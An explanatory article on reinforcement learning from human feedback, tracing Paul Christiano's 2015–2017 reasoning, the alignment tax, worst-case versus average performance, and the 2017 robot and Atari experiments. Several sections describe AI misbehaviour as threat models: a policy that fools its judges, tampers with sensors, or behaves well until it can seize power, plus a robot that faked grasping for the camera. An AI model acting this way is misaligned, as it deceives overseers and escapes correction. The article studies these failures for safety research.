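# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a competitive alignment baseline without worst-case guarantees

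## What competitive, worst-case robust and baseline mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to do what human judges rate highly. It suits tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula but most people can recognise, such as a helpful answer or a readable summary. The method became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. AI companies still use it, though Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one part of "post-training", the steps that turn a raw language model into a product.

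Paul Christiano and other safety researchers developed RLHF for deep neural networks from 2017 on. They were working on alignment, which Christiano described in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan as getting an AI system to try to do what its user wants. They say they knew that RLHF gave no worst-case guarantees, but chose it because it was practical, reduced performance only slightly, and could serve as a foundation for harder schemes and a baseline to compare them with. These terms have fairly exact meanings, and much of the later argument about RLHF depends on them.

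### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a model that can already make some attempt at the task. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a base model, meaning one that had learned only to predict text. They hired about 40 contractors, had them write example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a preliminary stage called supervised fine-tuning. RLHF proper followed in three steps and produced InstructGPT.

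1. Collect comparisons. The model wrote several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst.
2. Fit a reward model. This is a second network, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts it until the answers that people preferred get the higher scores, using a formula that turns the gap between two scores into a probability of preference.
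3. Train the policy. "Policy" is the name for the model under training, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible output. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well.

The last step uses no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors. This makes the method practical, since no team could read every answer a policy produces during training. It is also the method's weak point, because the policy learns to score well on a prediction of what some people preferred, fitted to a sample of answers. Developers can collect fresh comparisons on the new policy's answers and repeat the process, but the policy still depends on the prediction.

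### Competitive methods and the alignment tax

An alignment method is competitive if a developer gives up little performance, compute or design freedom by using it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses proposals separately for training competitiveness, roughly the resources needed to produce the system, and performance competitiveness, how well the finished system does its work. A method can do well on one and badly on the other.

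Safety researchers care about competitiveness because of commercial competition. Christiano, who made competitiveness one of three requirements for alignment research, described to Filan an AI system whose outputs are valuable to a company but carry some chance of disaster. Nobody at the company understands why the outputs are valuable or why they might be disastrous. If the company discards them, competitors can capture the value it gave up, and over time the people willing to run the risk end up in charge. So a safety method that puts its users at a large disadvantage works only if nearly everyone agrees to use it.

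A method's alignment tax is the disadvantage of using it. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a talk Christiano gave in August 2019, crediting the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page describes two extremes, no tax, where developers lose nothing by aligning a system and so have no reason to deploy an unaligned one, and the maximum tax, where aligning the system destroys all its performance. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, divides the tax into lost performance, development effort and delay before release.

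Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, according to figures from Ouyang and colleagues. Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT's total development cost, including researchers and labelling, was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's. The whole process took about nine months the first time and about three months later on.

Lost performance is harder to quantify. Leike suggests counting the extra computing needed to recover it. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100%. He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive where customers can switch suppliers easily. The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, which are awkward to use because they only continue the text they are given.

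How much capability a model loses in safety training also varies. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model, to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on short refusals of harmful requests. The model's average safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rephrased the same training examples in its own words, its accuracy after fine-tuning was 48.7% and its safety score was 96.3%.

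Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, went further and eliminated the tax, which they define as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. At each training step, they remove any part of the safety update that would damage reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. On this evidence, "competitive" is a finding about a particular method on a particular model, and a better training method can overturn it.

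### Average and worst-case performance

An output's loss is a number that measures how bad it is. Average performance is the expected loss over a distribution of inputs, which weights the loss on each input by how often that input occurs. Worst-case performance is the largest loss on any allowed input, however rare. For example, suppose a system has a loss of 1,000 on one input in a million and zero on the rest. Its worst-case loss is 1,000, but its average loss is 0.001 if all inputs are equally likely.

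Ordinary machine learning, including RLHF, reduces a model's average loss across inputs, whereas a worst-case guarantee would bound its maximum loss. In alignment research, the guarantee only has to rule out catastrophic behaviour, not every mistake, but it must do so on every input.

Passing random tests does not show that a model is worst-case robust. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes all of 10,000 random tests is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. A developer whose model passes them all can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that it fails at most about 3 times in 10,000. At 10 million uses a day, that bound still allows about 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

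Test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper also found that many queries a model nearly always refuses occasionally draw a harmful answer, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will always refuse. The researchers therefore estimated each query's probability of producing a bad answer and extrapolated from the most dangerous queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This helps a developer decide whether to release a model, but it is still a forecast, and it assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

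The bound of 3 in 10,000 depends on the same assumption, and real use violates it. A model might always fail on one type of request that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the test inputs. Ten thousand tests would miss this failure about 90% of the time. If that type of request grows to 1 in 100 after launch, the same model will fail 100,000 times a day.

An adversary makes matters worse by searching for an input that makes the model fail and then using it as often as they like. The failure rate on random tests then hardly matters, because the risk depends on whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find.

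In his interview with Filan, Christiano gave the example of a system that works well in training but once in every quadrillion decisions decides to start killing all the humans. No feasible amount of sampling would reveal this behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano worked at the time, is trying to estimate the probability of such behaviour from a model's internal structure, without waiting for a bad sample, but important parts of that plan do not exist yet.

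Christiano also uses "worst case" in another sense. In *My research methodology* he looks for competitive training methods that would prevent an AI system from strategically deceiving people, whatever turns out to be true about what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change with size. The worst case there concerns possible facts about the technology, whereas the complaint that RLHF lacks a worst-case guarantee is about inputs.

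### Oversight failures and catastrophe failures

In December 2022, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguished two kinds of problems with plain RLHF, in which people judge outputs without help. The two kinds of problems need different remedies.

An oversight failure occurs when training rewards the wrong behaviour because the judge evaluates it badly. Sometimes the judge cannot tell which output is better. Christiano told Filan that he would find it very hard to say which of two infrastructure bills drafted by an AI system was better, and feedback from a judge in that position cannot train the system to draft good ones. A confidently wrong judge is worse, because training then favours whatever caused the error, and a policy that misleads the judge outscores an honest one.

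Waiting for results helps people judge a system's actions, up to a point. A person can judge an email better after seeing the reply, and perhaps better still after seeing how the friendship develops over three years. But Christiano warned that longer horizons also give the system more room to manipulate the measures people use to judge it.

Oversight failures need not be rare and can occur on ordinary inputs. If the same mistaken judges also supply the loss in the evaluation, these failures stay hidden, and a good average score may not reflect the system's true average performance.

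A catastrophic failure can happen even with perfect judges. A policy with its own aim might behave well for as long as bad behaviour would be corrected. It would act as an honest policy would on every training input and earn the same ratings, so even accurate feedback on those inputs could not distinguish the two. If it later reached a position from which it could seize power, it would do so. The judges would give that action the lowest possible rating, but by then they could not retrain the policy.

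The difference is whether there is time to correct the system. Christiano argued to Filan that continual retraining is enough if every decision has low stakes and the feedback is good: the system does some bad things when conditions change, its developers add those cases to the training data, and its behaviour recovers. That argument fails once a single action can do irreversible harm. Giving the judges better information addresses oversight failures, but does not by itself expose a policy that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to do harm. Researchers therefore also study methods such as adversarial training, which involves searching for inputs on which a model misbehaves and training it on them.

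### What a baseline is for

In machine learning, a baseline is a simple working method that researchers compare with a more complicated one to see whether the added complexity is worthwhile. Jones and colleagues used one to evaluate their forecasts of the risk of the single worst query. Their method models only the extreme tail, the few most dangerous queries, while the baseline fits a bell curve to the (transformed) risks of all the test queries. The baseline's forecasts were off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average and too low 72% of the time, compared with 1.7 orders of magnitude and 34% for their method. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude would look poor on its own, but the comparison shows that it is a clear improvement. Using the bell curve as a baseline did not amount to recommending that anyone rely on it.

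A baseline has to be a method that somebody might use, since beating a hopeless one proves nothing. Competitiveness matters here too, because an alignment method sets a meaningful standard for more ambitious ones only if developers can afford it and would be willing to adopt it. Ouyang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning as the simpler baseline that RLHF had to beat. RLHF can likewise serve as a baseline for schemes that give the judges AI assistance or search for rare failures.

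Christiano described RLHF to Filan in similar terms, calling it "the most basic thing you can do". It appealed to him because it makes clear the assumption it depends on, that a person can tell which of two behaviours is better. He added that he did not think it was the best approach.

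## 2015 to 2017: why start with human evaluations

Christiano spoke to Filan in 2021, when RLHF was already working on language models. People who explain a successful decision years later may remember it as better planned than it was, so what he wrote beforehand is better evidence. That writing includes early blog posts, slides from January 2017, and a long essay from February 2017, four months before the first paper on RLHF with deep networks.

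### Aligning the AI that people were likely to build

In November 2016 Christiano argued that alignment research should focus on "prosaic AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A prosaic version would use known kinds of learning algorithms with more data and computing power, without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works.

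He put the chance that people would build it at more than 10%. He thought it deserved priority even at those odds, because alignment work mattered most if powerful AI came soon, and AI that came soon was more likely to be prosaic. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was about ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. He also expected any other kind of AGI to share many techniques with the prosaic kind, and therefore some of its problems.

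Some people thought it better to wait until the details of the design were known. Christiano replied that knowing them in advance speeds up the research by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. If p is one in four, researchers who already know the right design are at most four times as efficient as researchers who bet on the most likely one today.

Christiano expected developers to train prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that a computer can calculate. He imagined an autonomous company trained to maximise profit, which is easy to calculate. The company might outcompete human organisations at selling widgets, but also at influencing governments and extorting rivals. Its shareholders would benefit only while they kept control of it. Nobody had a ready method for using reinforcement learning to train a system to pursue what people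 want instead of "some concrete and easily-calculated reward signal".

Human evaluations were an obvious candidate for the missing reward. In another early essay, *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano proposed assuming only that developers can train a system to do well on tasks where they can give it feedback. He advised against relying on much stronger assumptions, such as that developers know how the system represents the world internally.

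The obstacle was the amount of human work required. Christiano's early essay *Efficient feedback* uses the example of a system that answers questions. If people write example answers for it to imitate, training treats any answer that differs from theirs as worthless, and the system cannot learn to do better than the writers on questions that are easy for it. People could score the system's own answers instead, but those scores are of little use for training the next system, and the current one needs new scores as its answers change.

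As a remedy, *Efficient feedback* proposes training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and using it to train the answering system while both continue to learn. This is essentially RLHF. Christiano also considers whether the evaluator should give absolute scores or compare answers, and notes that comparisons can become stricter as the system improves. He wanted cheaper feedback both because several of the approaches to controlling AI that interested him needed a lot of human interaction and because the expense was already holding up experiments on them.

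### Secure, competitive and scalable

Christiano set out his standards for alignment research in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (6 February 2017). He wanted methods that were secure, competitive and scalable, and thought most research programmes were very unlikely to produce any.

A secure method works acceptably even when an adversary influences the system's environment. Christiano asked researchers to plan for "the least convenient world" and to support a method with argument and analysis as well as trials. He hoped that AI systems would never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people controlled the hardware and the training process. As with a worst-case guarantee, this did not require good performance on every input.

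He worried less about human attackers than about a future in which anyone or anything with money could launch attacks and earn more money by doing so. He also thought powerful AI might arrive while technology was accelerating, which would leave less time to experiment and correct mistakes.

Christiano considered an alignment method competitive if the relative amount of extra resources it needs shrinks towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. If C is the resources that go into a system and a(C) is the extra resources for alignment, a(C)/C must approach zero as C grows. Suppose a(C) is the square root of C. A system that takes 100 units then needs 10 more, or 10%, while a system that takes a million needs 1,000 more, or 0.1%. A constant 1% overhead fails this test because the ratio never shrinks. In an online exchange with the programmer Wei Dai, Christiano had first asked for a fixed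 amount of extra work regardless of the project's size, but withdrew that as too strong.

He expected society to accept some loss of efficiency in return for control, but thought that competition between countries would make it hard to agree on a large loss. In a 2018 interview he called competitive pressure "in some sense, the only reason there's a problem". He then qualified this by saying that people would still want to get richer quickly even if nobody forced them to hurry, and that perhaps a third of the problem would remain.

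A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning algorithms become much more powerful. Hand-written reward functions don't meet this standard, and hand-built assumptions about what people value probably don't either. A method that needs constant repair might also be uncompetitive, because developers would have to keep funding alignment research to keep it working. This problem would be worst if AI took over much of AI research and capabilities began to change very fast.

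A reason common to all three headings is that researchers can easily decide a weaker method will probably be all right, even though it is very hard to say when it will fail or how serious the consequences will be. Christiano thought a strict standard would keep researchers honest. If the standard turned out to be impossible to meet, he wanted them to find out exactly why, so that people could prepare for a future without a fully satisfying solution.

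### Where human feedback fitted in

*Directions and desiderata* divides the work into three research areas, and learning from human feedback belongs to only one of them.

The first is reliability, which means acceptable behaviour in the worst case as well as on average. Deployed systems all operate in the same world, so a single change in conditions might make many of them fail together. Christiano listed possible remedies, including adversarial training and acting only where many separately trained models agree. He thought the problem looked "really hard" and that machine learning researchers were neglecting it because they mostly worked on average performance.

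Reward learning, the second area, covers ways of giving a system the right objective. One is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want by watching what they do. The other is to ask people which behaviour they prefer and train the system accordingly, an idea that Christiano traced to work from 2001. He judged both "much closer to working" than anything on the reliability list, but still "not yet competitive, scalable, or secure". Human feedback was expensive and hard to elicit accurately. It could also fail when a judge needed to know where a piece of work came from. For example, someone looking at a painting may be unable to tell that it is derivative, even if they would much prefer an original one.

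The third area, amplification, is about exceeding human performance without abandoning human preferences. People can train a system to draw up city plans that sound good to them, but training it to plan cities better than any person could would require spending billions of dollars building its proposals to see which ones work.

Human feedback on its own also fails Christiano's scalability requirement. As an example of a method that does not scale, he describes an agent trained on a reward that only approximates what people want. The agent is likely to fail once it becomes sophisticated enough, unless the reward becomes more sophisticated too. A reward model fitted to people's comparisons is such an approximation.

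Christiano's January slides, *Scalable AI control* (2017), show what he wanted to build on top of feedback. He starts from a "benchmark AI", meaning whatever AI system works, and seeks an "aligned analog" that is nearly as efficient and remains so as the ingredients improve. For reinforcement learning, he proposes that an expert first train a weak agent, for instance by giving it feedback. The expert and the agent then work together, taking more time, to find better decisions than the agent could find alone. Those decisions train the next agent, and the process repeats. The slides list training the first weak agent as an unsolved problem, followed by "robust learning".

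In March 2018 Christiano described one of these benchmarks in detail. It was itself a system trained on human evaluations. People would score sequences of actions together with their predicted results, and a reward function would learn to predict the scores. A search procedure like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would then look for sequences that scored highly. Christiano called this benchmark unaligned and gave two main reasons.

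The first risk was oversight failure. As the system's plans became too complicated to follow, people would have to judge them by what the sensors showed, and tampering with the sensors is often easier than improving the world. The second risk was catastrophic failure. Many networks could do equally well in training, including ones that had learned the wrong goals, and many such systems might turn against people at the same time. Christiano added a case that combines the two, in which the reward function gives a very high score to a terrible outcome that never came up in training.

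He thought his research had a chance of producing a system that was nearly as good as the benchmark and would do nothing terrible. Nine months after he and his colleagues had published their first results with human feedback, he was treating a more powerful version of the same approach as the dangerous competitor.

### Objections from the time

Some of Christiano's readers doubted that such strict requirements were a good guide to research. One of them, probably the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commented under a January 2019 repost of *Directions and desiderata* that the requirements were very difficult to satisfy and perhaps unnecessary. The commenter worried that researchers might work on robustness for years without either succeeding or learning why they could not. Meanwhile, the systems that companies trained might turn out robust enough never to fail catastrophically, even though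 nobody could prove it, and most of the work would have been wasted. The commenter was not very confident in this argument because it rested on pessimism about conceptual research, and such research had occasionally been very important.

Wei Dai had raised a related doubt in the earlier exchange. He thought efficient aligned AI was almost certainly possible in principle, so nobody was likely to find a fundamental reason why it could not exist. He expected many smaller difficulties, because a system that has to respect complicated human values is harder to design, maintain and secure than one with a simple goal. These difficulties might never disappear entirely. Christiano replied that he was looking at particular research programmes. For each, he hoped to find either a way to align its products with little loss of efficiency or a convincing argument that there was none. In the second case,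 people would know to treat that programme with care.

Both objections concern the standard for a finished solution, and neither is much of a reason to avoid experiments with human feedback. If the strict requirements can't be met, methods that work tolerably well in practice become more important.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on alignment since before deep learning took off, had a more basic objection. Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, summarized the disagreement and checked MIRI's side with Nate Soares, one of its leading researchers. In MIRI's view, training searches through possible minds for one that performs well, and that mind will probably have values quite unlike ours. Patching each failure as it appears would not fix the underlying problem. If people understood reasoning as well as they understand a simple chess algorithm,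 they could build a system on that understanding and explain its behavior. Without such an explanation, MIRI's researchers saw little reason to believe a system was aligned.

This objection applies to the first step of Christiano's plan as well as the later ones. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued that an agent able to help build better aligned agents would have to be very capable, and that training on human labels could not make such an agent safe. Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* quotes Christiano's reply that misalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens". Christiano said it comes from specific pressures in training, and he hoped to build weak agents without those pressures and combine them without adding any.

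Christiano had already responded in 2016 to the general claim that nobody can align prosaic AGI. The claim covers every method anyone might think of, and he had seen no argument rigorous enough to support it. If it was true, he wanted strong evidence, because AI researchers would need it before they seriously considered another approach or began to coordinate. MIRI also addressed machine learning in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), which surveyed eight areas of research on aligning learning systems as they become more capable. Its two main topics were how to specify the right objective and how to avoid harm when the objective is wrong.

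No experiment available in 2017 could have settled the dispute, because it was about systems at least as capable as people, and the agents that researchers could then train with human feedback played Atari games.

### What Christiano and Cotra said later

In January 2023, Christiano published an account of why he had worked on RLHF. ChatGPT had been out for two months, and some safety researchers were blaming RLHF for speeding up AI development. He wrote that since 2015 he had considered human evaluation of a model's actions the simplest plausible basis for alignment. He had also expected simple versions to run into both oversight failures and catastrophe failures.

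He recalls that few people were interested in these difficulties. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many in alignment, thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons. The harder schemes he cared about also relied on expensive feedback, so nobody could try them until the simple version worked. He took on RLHF to make work on those schemes possible and to give people a reason to do it. He first considered using an algorithm to simulate the human judge, but Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing.

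Christiano also argued more generally for building the simple method first, because warnings about a speculative flaw in RLHF persuade few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. Some other alignment research mattered only if RLHF required an impossible amount of feedback, and building RLHF would show whether it did.

Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had given a similar explanation in 2022. She had argued that training on human feedback alone would probably end with AI systems taking control, and a reader asked why safety-minded people worked on it. Cotra replied that many of them, including Christiano, agreed with her about the danger but, as she understood it, had three reasons for the work. Human feedback was better than fully automated rewards, such as winning games or predicting the next word, and they wanted to move the culture of AI companies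 away from automated rewards. Other alignment schemes couldn't be tested until human feedback worked well. Human feedback also provided a realistic baseline for judging new schemes. She added that safety researchers should not spend much more time refining plain human feedback.

### Was the choice deliberate?

Christiano was defending his own past work in 2023, and Cotra was reporting other people's motives. The early documents support some of their claims better than others.

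There is good evidence that Christiano knew about the limits of reward learning. Months before any results came out, *Directions and desiderata* treated worst-case behaviour as a problem separate from reward learning and harder, and said that reward learning did not yet meet any of the three requirements. A few paragraphs later, Christiano mentioned that he was "currently working on a project in this area", almost certainly the one that led to the first RLHF paper.

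He also planned from the start to build on human feedback. *Efficient feedback* describes the cost of feedback as an obstacle to testing other ideas, and Christiano's slides present training a weak agent as the first step of a longer process. The first paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), also supports Cotra's point about automated rewards. It ends with the hope that powerful systems will serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

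In February 2017 Christiano wrote that RLHF was not yet competitive, so it is less accurate to say that he chose it because it was already practical and efficient. Jan Leike, his co-author on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, recalls in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that when he started he thought it "reasonably likely that it wouldn't really work". Competitiveness was a goal of the project. Christiano and colleagues aimed to do nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning while asking people about less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and they largely achieved this in their experiments.

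The method's design fits that goal. Soon after the paper appeared, a reader complained online about its "neural network black magic", the many settings that nobody could derive from first principles. Christiano replied that if the aim is to turn AI that works into AI that works and does what people want, one can simply copy the black magic. Amodei confirmed that they had added human feedback to a typical reinforcement learning system and changed little else. This applied the January slides' idea of a benchmark and its aligned analog to a real system.

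The idea of RLHF as a baseline for other alignment schemes appears only later. In the 2017 paper, "baseline" means reinforcement learning on the true reward, and RLHF is the new method meant to match it. The 2018 benchmark is closer to the later idea because it learns from human scores, but it was used to set the level of performance that a safe system had to match. Cotra's baseline is a test of safety, used to judge whether a new scheme aligns a system better than plain human feedback does. Christiano's remarks to Filan in 2021 suggest a similar view, but nothing he wrote between 2015 and 2017 describes RLHF this way.

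His memory of widespread scepticism is also hard to confirm. Christiano and colleagues wrote that using human feedback directly as the reward would be "prohibitively expensive", the practical objection he later recalled. But in February 2017 he had also described reward learning as "rapidly growing in popularity" and called reliability neglected.

The published work said less about the dangers than Christiano's own essays did. The main text of the 2017 paper warns that an agent can exploit weaknesses in a learned reward, but does not discuss rare catastrophic actions. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), acknowledges that the method is only as good as the judge's sense of what looks right. It describes a harmless oversight failure in which a simulated robot placed its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The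 team fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges see depth. Readers who wanted to know about rare catastrophic failures had to go to Christiano's blog.

Christiano's co-authors may have had different priorities. Their joint introduction raises concerns about misaligned AI, but only after the claim that teaching agents goals that are hard to specify would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". Almost all the evidence that the work was a deliberate first step towards harder alignment schemes comes from Christiano's own writing.

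## 2017: the first experiments with deep networks

Christiano's co-authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the team published its results in June 2017. Earlier researchers had already trained agents on people's comparisons, but on small problems, such as control tasks with four degrees of freedom, where they could assume that the reward was a simple combination of hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues wanted to know whether this would also work, with a practical amount of human feedback, for simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and for Atari games that the agent sees only as images.

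### How the training worked

A judge watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The judge could also call a tie, or answer "can't tell", which made the program discard the pair. Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a short guide to each task and instructions to pick the clip in which "better things happen". For a robot called Hopper, for example, they had to judge first by movement to the right and use height to break ties. Before judging an Atari game, the contractors had to play it for five minutes.

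The three steps of RLHF run at the same time here, so the judge sees the agent's current behavior as well as its early behavior. Questions are most frequent at the start. In the Atari games, the judge first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy, and the rate of questions fell as training went on.

The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the judge's choices, and the program averaged their outputs. To select pairs for the judge, the program drew ten times as many candidates as it needed, had each network predict the judge's choice, and sent the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The networks should disagree where the choices so far have not settled the answer. Christiano and colleagues called this method "a crude approximation" and found that random pairs worked better on some tasks. In a follow-up from the same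 two companies, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) dropped the method, finding that it did no better than random selection and slowed the reward model down.

The 2017 team also had to keep the agent from learning the goal in some other way. Robot simulators usually end an attempt when the robot falls over, from which the agent can learn that falling is bad, and Atari games display the score. The team removed those endings and covered the score with a black patch.

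### From choices to rewards

The reward model gives a number to every time step. Adding up these numbers over a clip gives its predicted total, R. The model's predicted probability that the judge will prefer clip A to clip B is then

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Chess rating systems use the same principle to calculate the probability that one player beats another from the difference between their ratings.

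Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to what the judge actually chose. For one comparison it is

loss = −[μ_A × log P(A preferred) + μ_B × log P(B preferred)]

If the judge chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. For a tie, both are one half. The total loss is the sum over all comparisons.

Suppose the model predicts totals of 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first clip is 7.39/10.11, or 0.73. If the judge chooses the first clip, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge chooses the second, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the totals towards the opposite order.

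Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. The judge's choices therefore do not determine the overall level of the rewards, so the program rescales the rewards to a standard average and spread before the policy trains on them.

People also make careless mistakes, even when the right answer is obvious. Under the plain formula, one such mistake on a pair whose totals differ by 10 adds about 10 to the loss, as much as 32 correct predictions like the one above. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. This changes the 0.73 to 0.71 and limits the loss from any one mistake to about 3.

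The researchers asked people to compare clips because people gave comparisons more consistently than numerical scores. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons also worked much better than one trained on the clips' exact true total rewards. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

To measure success, the team mostly used tasks that already had a true reward, such as the game score, and hid it from the agents that learned from comparisons. Some of these agents learned from human choices and others from "synthetic" labels, produced by a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. The team also trained agents directly on the true reward. Comparing their performance with that of the synthetic-label agents shows how much is lost by learning from comparisons, and comparing the synthetic-label and human-label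 agents shows how much is lost or gained by using a human judge.

With 700 labels, agents on eight simulated robot tasks nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, which surprised the team. They suggested that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues added that the difference might also come from the scale of the rewards or a setting that encourages exploration.

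Human labels were typically between half as useful and just as useful as synthetic ones. The exception was a robot called Ant, which learned considerably better from human labels. The judges had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

The seven Atari games were harder, and the team used 5,500 human labels for each. With synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and eventually came close on Seaquest and Qbert. They improved a lot on Space Invaders and Breakout but never matched it. Agents trained on human labels usually performed about as well as those trained on synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as those trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels.

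In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom gets any reward to learn from. The judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter than the paper in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, where they wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout.

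Each result with human labels comes from a single run, whereas results with synthetic labels are averages of three runs for Atari and five for the robots. A difference between human and synthetic labels on any one game could therefore be chance. Human guidance helped on Ant and Enduro, but this benefit did not generalise well. Ibarz and colleagues later found that human labels did better than synthetic ones in only one of nine games and clearly worse in three. Their judges tried to encourage promising exploration but instead trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

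Unlike the earlier tasks, the backflip had no true reward. One author compared about 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, while Hopper accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's announcement. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and do it again. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and thought the resulting flip was much less elegant. With similar amounts of feedback, they taught another robot to move forward on one leg (800 comparisons) and an Enduro car to stay level with the traffic instead of passing it (1,300).

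The evidence for these behaviours is a set of videos, and the people who gave the feedback also judged whether it had worked. Still, the videos are easy to check, and in a public reproduction Matthew Rahtz used human preferences to train an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars.

### What the feedback cost

The usual objection at the time was that deep reinforcement learning needs far more experience than any person could judge. An Atari agent in these experiments trained for 50 million time steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at the speed the judges saw. The judges compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, so they saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55%. For the backflip, they compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, which come to 45 minutes out of 70 hours, or about 1%. Christiano and colleagues' paper gives the share as less than 1%, but its conference abstract and the DeepMind announcement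 both put it at about 0.1%, which is too low for either case.

Renting a machine with one graphics processor for the day it took to do one Atari run cost about $25. Five thousand labels took roughly five hours and would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Paying somebody the same wage to watch the whole run in real time would have cost about $6,700.

Short clips helped to reduce the human time needed for each comparison. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare entire attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons, but used less than ten times as much human time. Shortening the clips saves time only up to a point, because judges need a moment to work out what is happening in even a very short clip.

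These figures resolve the objection for Atari games and simple simulated robots. Even there, labelling more than doubled the cost of a run, so the method was not yet competitive in the sense of adding only a small percentage to the cost. It was still cheap in absolute terms, and Christiano and colleagues thought that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost about as much as labelling.

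Christiano's definition of competitive required the overhead to shrink for larger systems. Whether it would depended on how many labels harder tasks would need and who could supply them, which the experiments did not test. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) pointed out that tasks such as cooking a meal or sending emails would need more feedback, which could be expensive. Amodei told the reporter that the results were limited to very simple environments, and suggested that judges might convey more in less time by using language or pointing at parts of the screen. Leike and colleagues also wrote that the number of comparisons would have to fall before anyone could use the method on real-world problems.

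### When the reward model stopped learning

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see what each contributed. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning and none during training, so the reward model never learned from the agent's later behaviour. They used almost as many labels as before (5,000 instead of 5,500 in the Atari games), but the agent did badly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

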